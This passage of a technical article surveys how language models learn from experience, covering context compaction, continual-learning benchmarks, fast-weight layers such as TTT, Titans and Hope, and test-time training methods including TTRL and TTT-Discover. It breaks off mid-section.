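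One plausible reason is that softmax makes attention weights add up to one, so irrelevant tokens compete with relevant ones. If one useful token scores 5 points higher than each of 100 others, it gets about 60% of the total weight. With 100,000 others, it gets about 0.15%. Real models have many attention layers and can learn much larger gaps between scores, so the effect need not be this severe.

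The best recent measurements come from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays an obscure board game ten times and takes notes during and between games. Each game has 21 possible objectives. In August 2026, Epoch AI compared compacting the context at 250,000 tokens with waiting until it reached about 90% of the model's maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with early compaction, a difference of almost three objectives. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher and GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.4 points higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

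GPT-5.5 did better with a summary than with its own full history, while Fable 5 used the extra detail well. By September, Epoch AI had found that only the Fable models gained significantly from the higher setting. The advertised size of a context window is therefore a poor guide to how much experience a model can use, which varies a lot between models of similar age.

### Measuring learning separately from ability

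A high score on a long series of tasks does not show that a model learned anything along the way, because a strong model may have been able to do them from the start. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for example, contains 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise a failed submission once.

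Across the set-ups, the median pass rate was 62.5% for the first assignment and 8.3% for all five. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five about 9.5% of the time, so agents that learned nothing could have produced similar figures. But the later assignments have longer checklists, so the agents may have been learning while the work got harder. Separating the effects of learning and difficulty would require a comparison with agents whose memory was wiped before each assignment.

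Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made that kind of comparison. They ran each system once with its experience carried over from problem to problem, and once with a reset before every problem. The difference is the gain. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, they divide it by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with history}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}$$

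Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If the maximum is 1, a system that averages 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with its history has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Even a perfect learner would usually fall short of 100%, because it starts each sequence with no experience.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences, and each sequence has a hidden pattern that a model could not have learned in training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent gets more reward for using fewer exploratory queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change names and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

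The table gives the published gains for ten of the twelve systems, along with those on the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which the data company Snorkel AI helps to run. "Full history" means the model keeps everything in its context. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex compact their history automatically.

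| System | Model | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 24.1 | 30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 24.1 | 39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.9 | 18 |
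| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 22.4 | 18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 27 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 15.6 | 14 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 7.7 | 63 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 3.6 | 15 |

All of these systems learned something, but none closed much more than a quarter of the gap. Most of the top system's learning was in sales forecasting and mapping radio transmitters, and it learned very little in poker, epidemiology or fixing software. Systems often failed by forming a wrong belief early and sticking to it despite feedback.

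Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems is too strong for some of the comparisons. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had about the same gain as the full history in the paper and a higher one on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard figure for GPT-5.4 with a notepad is double the paper's. The results are also of little use for judging the best models of late 2026, since the newest Claude model on the leaderboard is Opus 4.7, from April. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard has human scores for comparison.

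### When experience from different tasks gets mixed

The full history may do well on this benchmark partly because each sequence contains only one kind of problem. An office assistant might handle an invoice, then a complaint, then a spreadsheet. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this variety by shuffling the six sequences together with 97 banking conversations, keeping each sequence's problems in order. It also used newer models.

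With no memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.130 out of a maximum of 1, and one shared history raised this only to 0.168. Claude Opus 5's score was effectively unchanged, going from 0.178 to 0.169. Philip and colleagues then had a language model sort each new problem into a group before the agent started, so the agent saw only that group's history. Scores rose to 0.387 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.340 for Opus 5. When the sorting model could also choose among several kinds of memory, scores reached 0.464 and 0.401, at about a third of the cost of the shared history. Both models could learn from experience in context, but they needed the right experience selected for them.

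*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found the same interference in code repair, where an instruction learned from one type of bug could hurt performance on others. Restricting retrieval to notes from the same type of bug raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 without changing the stored notes. Still, *SCLATE* (2026) found that every memory set-up it tested across ten models beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

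Whether a test detects such differences depends on how its tasks relate to each other. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) builds sequences in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working. Across coding, research and language tasks, it compares these with ordinary sequences that do not guarantee such overlap. The paper's own memory system, MemProbe, stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable.

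The purpose-built sequences separated good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely distinguished them. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. The accuracies listed for Shu and colleagues include 66.7% on a purpose-built coding sequence and 44.5% on an ordinary one. The listing has no scores for the same agents without memory, so this gap does not measure learning. The qualitative result is still a reason for caution when benchmarks made of unrelated tasks show no benefit from memory.

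### Newer models learn more from their notes

Epoch AI's board game gives the clearest evidence of change over time. Epoch AI measures learning by taking a model's better score from the last two of ten games and subtracting its better score when it plays only two games. In July 2026 the differences were about zero or negative, and Epoch AI published its first results under the title "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice". By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives out of 21 in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

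The weights were frozen throughout, so this learning came from notes and compaction summaries. An outside audit in July had found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI chose not to make the models tidy up because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. It reports that more capable models now take better notes. A three-month change on one game is thin evidence for a general trend, but it suggests that the weak results from early 2026 were partly due to the models of the time rather than a fixed limit of written memory.

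It is less clear how far this kind of practice can go. A person can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games, but stopped in September because the extra games had added little for their cost. Most of those runs predate the models with the highest learning scores, which may gain more from longer practice.

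## Layers whose weights change as the model reads

The designs without a transformer's growing cache of keys and values store the text in a small set of weights, whose size stays the same however long the text is. Researchers call these fast weights and the frozen weights around them slow weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1980s. Unlike notes and longer context windows, this method changes the model's weights during inference.

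### Adding to a memory and correcting it

A fast-weight layer takes a gradient step on each new piece of input:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the fast weights after input $x_t$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell$ is an inner loss. Developers use the same rule in training. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. For example, the layer might have to predict the next token, which the model is about to read.

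These updates are the inner loop. In the outer loop, before release, the developer runs the inner loop on many texts and adjusts the slow weights until the predictions are good. The slow weights determine what goes into the memory, and the outer loop usually also sets the fast weights' starting values.

The inner loss determines what happens when new information contradicts old. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at zero, and it answers a query by multiplying that weight by a key. The key for one supplier is 1. An assistant reads that this supplier's invoices go in folder 2, and later that they go in folder 6. The simplest rule multiplies each value by its key and adds the result to the weight. The weight becomes 2 and then 8, so the memory returns folder 8, which was in neither instruction.

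The delta rule corrects the memory instead. Its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(Wk - v)^2$ for key $k$ and value $v$, which gives the update

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,(W_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t$$

With a step size of 1, the first update gives 0 − (0 − 2) = 2 and the second gives 2 − (2 − 6) = 6. The memory now returns the right folder. With a step size of 0.5, it would reach only 3.5. Real keys are long lists of numbers, so correcting the entry for one supplier also shifts the entries for suppliers with similar keys.

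Linear attention, the simplified attention that can carry out a gradient step, uses the adding rule. This rule is faster because the additions do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them all at once, whereas each delta-rule correction depends on what the memory already holds.

### TTT layers and Titans

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced attention with test-time training (TTT) layers. Each layer contains a small model, either a single matrix or a two-layer network. The layer turns each token into a key and a value, and the small model learns to predict the value from the key, with squared error as the inner loss. The outer loop learns how to make the keys and values, so it effectively determines what the small model learns to predict. The small model's weights are reset to the same initial values at the start of each new sequence.

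To save time, the layer handles tokens in batches of 16 and computes all the gradients in a batch from the weights at the end of the previous batch. This is a compromise between computing each gradient from weights updated after the previous token and computing them all from the starting weights. In a network of 125 million weights reading 2,048 tokens, treating the whole text as one batch gave a perplexity of 14.05 (lower is better). Batches of 16 reduced it to 12.35, the largest gain from any of the changes that Sun and colleagues tested.

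They trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, with more training text for the larger ones, and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory. The version with a single matrix did about as well as Mamba on texts of 2,000 tokens and better at 8,000. Over 32,000 tokens, the transformer and both kinds of TTT layer kept predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, so the TTT layers were making some use of the distant text. Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. The version with a two-layer network made the best use of long texts, but it ran slowly because it moved so much data in and out of the chip's memory.

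Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the squared-error loss and added two terms:

$$M_t = (1-g_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = c_t\,S_{t-1} - \eta_t\,G_t$$

The memory $M$ is again a small network, and $G_t$ is the gradient of its loss on token $t$. The gradient is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly, so Behrouz and colleagues at Google treat its size as a measure of surprise. $S$ carries a share $c_t$ of that surprise from one token to the next, since the details after a surprising event are often worth keeping too. The gate $g_t$ controls forgetting. A gate of 0.5 halves the memory's contents before the next write. The slow weights set $c_t$, $g_t$ and the step size $\eta_t$ afresh for each token. Ordinary attention still handles the most recent text.

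The largest Titans models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. The two best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. Behrouz and colleagues also ran needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must retrieve a short string hidden in a long, irrelevant text. On the hardest of these tests, at a length of 16,000 tokens, TTT layers scored zero, the Titans memory alone scored 80.6%, and the best combination of memory and attention scored 95.2%. Removing the forgetting gate worsened text prediction more than removing any other component.

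Google had not released its code when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design on a small scale in *Titans Revisited*. The memory helped, raising the main ranking score from 0.34 to 0.43 in a test of predicting which film a person would watch next, though an established method still did slightly better. They then froze everything else and kept training the memory on new text. After 50 passes the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly got worse.

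Di Nepi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the frozen network keeps producing the same keys and values while the memory drifts away from what that network was trained to use. Their models were tiny, and reading a news archive repeatedly is a different task from reading one document. Still, the result fits the idea that fast weights work because the outer loop trained the rest of the network to use them. Fast weights may not be much use for learning indefinitely.

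### Blocks that change at different speeds

A transformer has two kinds of memory. Attention takes in all the tokens in the context at once but retains nothing after the context ends. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of each block, processes one token at a time and holds much of what the model learned in training, and its weights never change during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding memory that updates at rates between these two extremes.

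Their design replaces each MLP with a chain of several. Each MLP in the chain collects gradients over a fixed number of tokens before updating its weights, so one might update every 500 tokens and another every few thousand. The loss depends on the task, and for language it is next-token prediction loss. MLPs that update often adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned. Slower ones change less and keep information longer, so they may still hold something useful that a faster one has lost.

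The full architecture, called Hope, puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. Titans turns tokens into keys and values with fixed weights, while Hope uses small memories that change as the model reads and generate the targets for their own updates. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer.

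In the experiment closest to continual learning, a model must learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material it reads, and then translate from both into English. Kalamang has very few speakers and barely appears in training data. Behrouz and colleagues compared plain in-context learning with a version of Hope that keeps ordinary attention and adds one, two or three levels of memory.

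When the models studied each language separately, every version of Hope did at least as well as in-context learning. When they studied the languages in sequence, in-context learning fell almost to the level the model had reached before reading anything. Each extra level of memory helped, and the version with three nearly matched in-context learning's score on each language alone. Behrouz and colleagues plot these results but don't list the scores.

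This reduction in forgetting comes from weights that changed during use. But the best version only roughly matched what an ordinary model achieves with one language at a time, and the sequence had just two steps, whereas a new employee learns hundreds of things in sequence. A second set of tests went somewhat further. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion weights to the new design, using 15 billion tokens of extra training, and had them sort texts into categories that arrived in stages, including 77 kinds of banking query. The converted models beat both in-context learning and two methods designed to prevent forgetting.

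### Training for the weights the model will have later

The inner loss in TTT layers and Titans is computed from keys and values inside one layer, and a layer can reduce that loss without the whole model getting better at predicting text. Tandon and colleagues' method, TTT-E2E (for "end-to-end"), instead uses the model's next-token loss from ordinary training as the inner loss.

Simply continuing to train a finished model on whatever it reads is an old technique called dynamic evaluation. It works less well than one might expect, and the reason is in the outer loop. Ordinary training looks for starting weights $W_0$ that minimise the first of these two averages over a text of $T$ tokens, while TTT-E2E minimises the second:

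$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Minimising the first average produces weights that predict well as they are, while minimising the second produces weights that predict well after the updates the model makes as it reads. To minimise the second, training must calculate how a change in the starting weights would alter every later update, which requires gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a small network without attention, which had access to only one token at a time. Updating during reading barely helped when the network started from ordinary weights, but when it started from weights trained for updating, it did almost as well as a network with full attention.

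The full-size model attends only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens it takes one gradient step, which updates MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. How much the model can absorb depends on how many blocks it updates. In a 24-block version, updating one or three blocks was not enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts, but updating six was.

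The main experiment used models of 3 billion weights trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text from books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, while the advantage of Mamba 2 and other fixed-memory designs shrank or disappeared as the text got longer. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Its weak point is training, which took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining happens. This is partly because the standard fast software for attention cannot compute gradients of gradients.

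Most of the advantage is in the early part of each text, and some appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made any update, so learning while reading can't explain all of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that ordinary weights have to suit anything that might come later in the text, whereas weights that change during reading only have to suit the next stretch, since the model will adjust them afterwards. If so, training the weights to be updated later makes the model better even before it updates them, and the comparison with full attention overstates what the updates themselves contribute.

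### Fast weights in existing models

All of these methods except the Llama version of Hope need a model trained from scratch, which is a serious obstacle when the best models cost so much to train. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, instead updates weights that a standard transformer already has, namely the last matrix in some of its MLPs. These matrices change after each chunk of 512 or 1,024 tokens and return to their original values when a new document begins, so that information from one document does not carry over into the next.

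Their inner loss trains the memory to store information about the tokens that follow, rather than about the current token. Suppose a supplier's name comes just before its account code in a document. Storing the code under the name makes the code more likely to be predicted when the name appears again, whereas storing the name under itself doesn't help. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a single simplified block.

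The update returns to plain addition and doesn't account for what the memory already holds, so 2 followed by 6 under the same key would again contribute 8. This lets the chip compute the changes for all the chunks in parallel. The model still has its ordinary attention to track details, which probably makes a crude memory more tolerable.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT. They tested both versions on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding planted strings and tracking variables through a long text. The version with In-Place TTT scored 78.7% against 74.3% at 64,000 tokens and 77.0% against 74.8% at 128,000, but was half a point behind at 4,000. At 64,000 tokens, the method also improved the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B by 2.7 points. The team also trained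 models of 4 billion weights from scratch on 120 billion tokens. With full attention, adding the method raised the RULER score at 16,000 tokens, twice the training length, from 6.6% to 20.0%.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, June 2026) describes TTT-NTP, which changes the same matrix but uses a different target. The target is the model's own internal state at the next position, after it has read the next token in context. During the extra training, TTT-NTP adds up changes chunk by chunk, like In-Place TTT. But when a user asks a question, it reads the prompt once, calculates a single best-fitting change from at most the last 8,192 tokens and applies it. It then writes the answer and restores the original weights.

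That calculation is a regression, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error over all the stored pairs. Given 2 and then 6 under one key, it would return about 4, the average. This is still the wrong folder, but it avoids a worse problem with addition, which writes a word again each time it appears. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the regression with simple addition, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell to 12.6%, below the unmodified model's 55.8%.

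The table gives average RULER scores over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. "Further training" means the same extra training without fast weights.

| Model | Extra training tokens | Released model | Further training | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP | Gain of TTT-NTP over released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 billion | 55.80 | 49.94 | 51.76 | 59.70 | +3.90 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.1 billion | 70.60 | 62.93 | 62.15 | 73.63 | +3.03 |
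| Qwen3-4B | 2 billion | 81.92 | 77.71 | 77.33 | 85.98 | +4.06 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 billion | 68.55 | 68.86 | 66.89 | 71.43 | +2.88 |

The gains mostly came on longer texts, and two of the models got slightly worse at 4,000 tokens. On 215 multiple-choice questions about real long documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama's score from 25.6% to 31.2% (12 more correct answers) and Mistral's from 26.5% to 30.2% (8 more). Each question has four options, so both models started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

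In-Place TTT does much worse in this experiment than in its own paper, scoring below the released model in all four cases. This is partly because Feng and colleagues compared it with a model that had received the same further training, and here further training alone lowered the scores of three models. Compared with models given the same further training, In-Place TTT scores higher on Llama and lower on the other three. It also had far less training to adapt, at most 2 billion tokens instead of 35 billion.

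The two papers' scores for the same models also differ surprisingly widely. Feng and colleagues' version of Llama-3.1-8B without fast weights scored above 91% at every length up to 32,000 tokens, while the released model scored between 47% and 65% in Ouyang and colleagues' test. Their TTT-NTP result for Llama therefore improves on a weak starting point, and it is unclear how much the method would help a model that already handles long texts well.

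### What a fixed-size memory loses

Ordinary attention is still much better at recalling exact details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a text of 128,000 tokens, and their model with full attention found it 99% of the time. TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time, about the same as a model with the same 8,000-token attention window but no fast weights. That window covers about 6% of the text. At 64,000 tokens, the window covers 12.5% and TTT-E2E scored 13%. TTT-E2E seems to have found the key only when the key was still in the window, with no help from the fast weights.

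Hope has a milder form of the same weakness. It beat the transformer at finding a simple pass-key, but when it had to pick the right key from several in a 16,000-token text, it scored 14.8% to the transformer's 61.4%. On a test of extracting facts from documents, Hope scored 41.9% and the transformer 67.3%. The version of Hope that keeps full attention roughly matched the transformer on the needle tests.

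This is what one would expect from compression. The inner loss rewards a memory for storing whatever helps predict the text, and an arbitrary string that appears once helps very little. In an office assistant, the fast weights might store a firm's vocabulary and the usual layout of its invoices but lose a supplier's bank account number. People forget such numbers too and look them up, so a sensible system would probably combine fast weights with attention or stored documents. But full attention brings back the growing computation that fast weights were meant to avoid.

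### Whether this merges learning with inference

These methods count as temporary updates because a gradient or a regression changes the model's weights while it is in use. The changes usually disappear with the text that caused them. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed".

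Sun and colleagues treat the changing weights in TTT layers as a hidden state, the running record that any recurrent network keeps as it reads, so even calling them weights may be generous. Like these weights, a transformer's store of keys and values changes with every token and is discarded at the end. If storing keys and values does not count as learning, it is hard to see why compressing the same information into a matrix should.

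The best reply is that the updates sometimes help even when there is nothing to compress. Tandon and colleagues tested TTT-E2E on 8,000-token texts with an 8,000-token attention window, so attention covered the whole text. The method still lowered the loss by 0.018, and the changes to the architecture made almost no difference without the updates. So training on a text can improve the model's predictions beyond what attention alone achieves. The effect is small, and part of it may arise because the starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text.

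*Nested Learning* goes much further and treats pretraining as in-context learning with an enormous context. On this view, training and inference differ only because nothing passes from the parts of a model that change quickly to the parts that change slowly. This is a useful description of the missing transfer, but it doesn't provide a way to carry it out. An assistant that learns a filing rule on Monday still needs some process to store the rule in weights that will persist until Tuesday.

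The mathematics doesn't require the weights to be reset. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot controller that trained on its own video stream and improved much more when the researchers let the changes build up. For language models, though, the outer loop has prepared the weights only for texts up to a certain length, 128,000 tokens in TTT-E2E. These experiments don't show what the weights would be like after a year of office work. A company would also have to store a separate set of weights for every user.

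Simple fast weights have already reached large models. According to Tandon and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot tested a layer called Gated DeltaNet at large scale in Kimi Linear. This layer combines the delta rule with a forgetting gate and alternates with attention layers. More elaborate designs have been tested at much smaller scales: 14 billion weights for In-Place TTT, 3 billion for TTT-E2E and 1.3 billion for Hope trained from scratch. A company could put delta-rule layers in a closed model without users noticing. Its documentation could still truthfully describe the trained weights as fixed, because the fast weights would start afresh in each session.

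TTT-E2E comes closest to joining learning with reasoning, because it also trains on what it writes. After every 1,000 tokens it generates, the model takes a gradient step on them before continuing, so a long reasoning trace would change the weights that produce the rest of the trace. Tandon and colleagues tried this only on models that had never learned to reason at length. They had the models continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens, and a separate language model assigned the results higher probability than text from a model with full attention. But the update trains the model to predict its own text, whether or not that text is right. If the model miscounts the invoices in step three, it trains on the miscount too, and no checker marks the answer wrong.

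## Changing the weights while working on one problem

TTT-E2E trains on its own output, whether or not that output is correct. Other methods also change the weights during a task, but they first use some information about which attempts are worth learning from. They differ mainly in the source of that information.

### Training data from the test problem itself

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues tried this on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Before answering, the system makes altered copies of the example pairs and trains on them with ordinary supervised learning. Rotating the grids, for example, usually gives an equally good puzzle, so three examples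 can become dozens. According to the summary in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), the training made the model better at such puzzles. But the approach needs solved examples in the question, which most questions don't have.

Without solved examples, a model can learn from a majority vote among its own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a question, and the software treats the most common one as correct, giving each attempt a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to a whole set of test questions at once. The trained model can do better than the majority vote that supplied its rewards, and it comes close to a model trained on the true answers. One reason may be that methods learned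 on questions where the vote is right also help on questions where it is wrong.

Training on the majority vote can also reinforce a mistake. In the earlier question about counting multiples of 3 and 5, the four traces answered 53, 53, 48 and 47. The correct answer is 47, but 53 wins the vote. GRPO would give the two traces that answered 53 an advantage of +1 each and the other two −1 each, so the update would make double counting more likely and the only correct method less likely.

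*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. First, a small sample may produce a different winner from a larger one, which more sampling or more cautious updates can make less likely. Second, the model's most common answer may be wrong however many times it tries, and in general the votes alone can't reveal this.

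AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero, gets its reward from a proof checker instead of a vote. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so the reward is reliable. But AlphaProof still has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. For its hardest problems, it therefore generates millions of variants, including easier ones, and trains on those before returning to the original. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe this method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind equates to a silver medal. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the training on variants contributed.

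### TTT-Discover

TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, goes furthest in devoting a model to one problem, using that problem as the entire training environment. The model doesn't have to stay good at anything else, or even produce good solutions on average. A run succeeds if one of 25,600 attempts produces record-breaking code, even if all the others fail.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use it on problems where a computer can give each attempt, a reasoning trace followed by code, a graded score. If the task is to write a fast GPU kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip), faster kernels score higher, and a kernel that gives wrong results scores zero.

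Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is the wrong target here. Suppose the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, but the two kernels would earn nearly the same reward. TTT-Discover instead gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$ in a group of $N$, the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

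and uses $w_i - 1$ as the advantage. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. When it is close to zero, the attempts are ranked much as in ordinary training, and when it is very large, only the best one counts.

The table compares the usual advantage, which is the reward minus the mean, with TTT-Discover's at $\beta = 1.9$. It uses three made-up rewards of 1, 3 and 4, whose mean is 2.67.

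| Reward | Advantage when training for the average | Advantage in TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.67 | −0.99 |
| 3 | +0.33 | −0.61 |
| 4 | +1.33 | +1.60 |

The middle attempt is better than average, so ordinary training makes it more likely. TTT-Discover makes it less likely, because it is worse than the best. (The published code makes a small change to the formula, leaving each attempt out of the average it is compared with.)

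The method sets $\beta$ separately for each group, raising it until the weights are as concentrated, by a standard measure, as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. For the three rewards above, this gives a $\beta$ of about 1.9. Late in a run, the rewards might be 4.01, 4.03 and 4.04. If $\beta$ stayed at 1.9, the advantages would be close to zero. The method would instead raise $\beta$ to about 190, which gives the same advantages as before, so the model keeps learning from tiny improvements.

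The other half of TTT-Discover's method is reusing earlier solutions. A model that starts from nothing each time can get only as far as one attempt allows, so TTT-Discover keeps an archive of up to 1,000 good solutions and asks the model to improve on one of them. It picks the starting solution with a formula, adapted from AlphaZero's tree search, that balances high scores against rarely tried options. AlphaZero averages the results that follow from a move, but TTT-Discover uses the best result, for the same reason that it doesn't train for the average.

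The base model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The training changes only a LoRA adapter. A run has 50 steps, each with 512 attempts at the problem followed by one gradient update, for a total of 25,600 attempts. At an average of 16,000 tokens per attempt, a run generates about 400 million tokens of reasoning and code on one problem. A run costs around $500.

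### Results in four fields

The table shows selected results. The "Guided search" column gives the best result from a system that builds on earlier attempts without changing any weights. Most of these results used stronger models than gpt-oss-120b. The next column gives the best of 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem | Best human | Guided search, frozen weights | Independent attempts, frozen weights | TTT-Discover |
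|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
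| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Denoising blood-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The mathematical problems ask for a function that proves a bound on some constant, and a better function gives a tighter bound. On the overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, TTT-Discover's improvement to the bound was 16 times as large as the previous record's, though it was only in the fifth decimal place. The function it found has 600 steps and is asymmetric, while the previous record function was symmetric. Independent sampling from the same model also beat the old record. TTT-Discover did not match the best known result on the second autocorrelation inequality, and a smaller model using the method tied the best known results on two circle-packing problems.

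The kernel results are the most impressive. TriMul is an operation used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and human experts had competed to speed it up. On the A100, TTT-Discover's kernel took less than half as long as the best human one, although training used timings only from the H100. The competition's organisers found that the kernel used a similar strategy to the best human solutions but executed it better. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human by a statistically significant margin.

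The AtCoder contests set optimisation problems drawn from industry, such as planning production. TTT-Discover would have won both contests, but its margin in contest 39 was only 65 points in 567,000. In that contest it also started from an earlier AI agent's program, which would have come fifth on its own. The biology task was to remove measurement noise from data showing which genes individual cells use. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that a better score on such a benchmark may not lead to better biological insight.

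### Is it the training or the search?

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that held the earlier Erdős record, also makes many attempts and builds on the good ones. It stores them and puts past solutions and their results into new prompts. The model's weights stay frozen, so it can use earlier findings only when they are in its prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare the model to a student who can never internalise the ideas behind an assignment.

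AlphaEvolve's scores come from Gemini 2.0 models, so comparing them directly with TTT-Discover's mixes the effect of the method with that of the model. An open-source version of AlphaEvolve, given the same model and number of attempts as TTT-Discover, did worse on all three mathematical inequalities in the table. But its prompts grew so long that many attempts filled the context window before finishing.

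A better test is to remove parts of TTT-Discover one at a time, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did for the TriMul kernel on the H100. Their timings differ slightly from the official ones in the earlier table.

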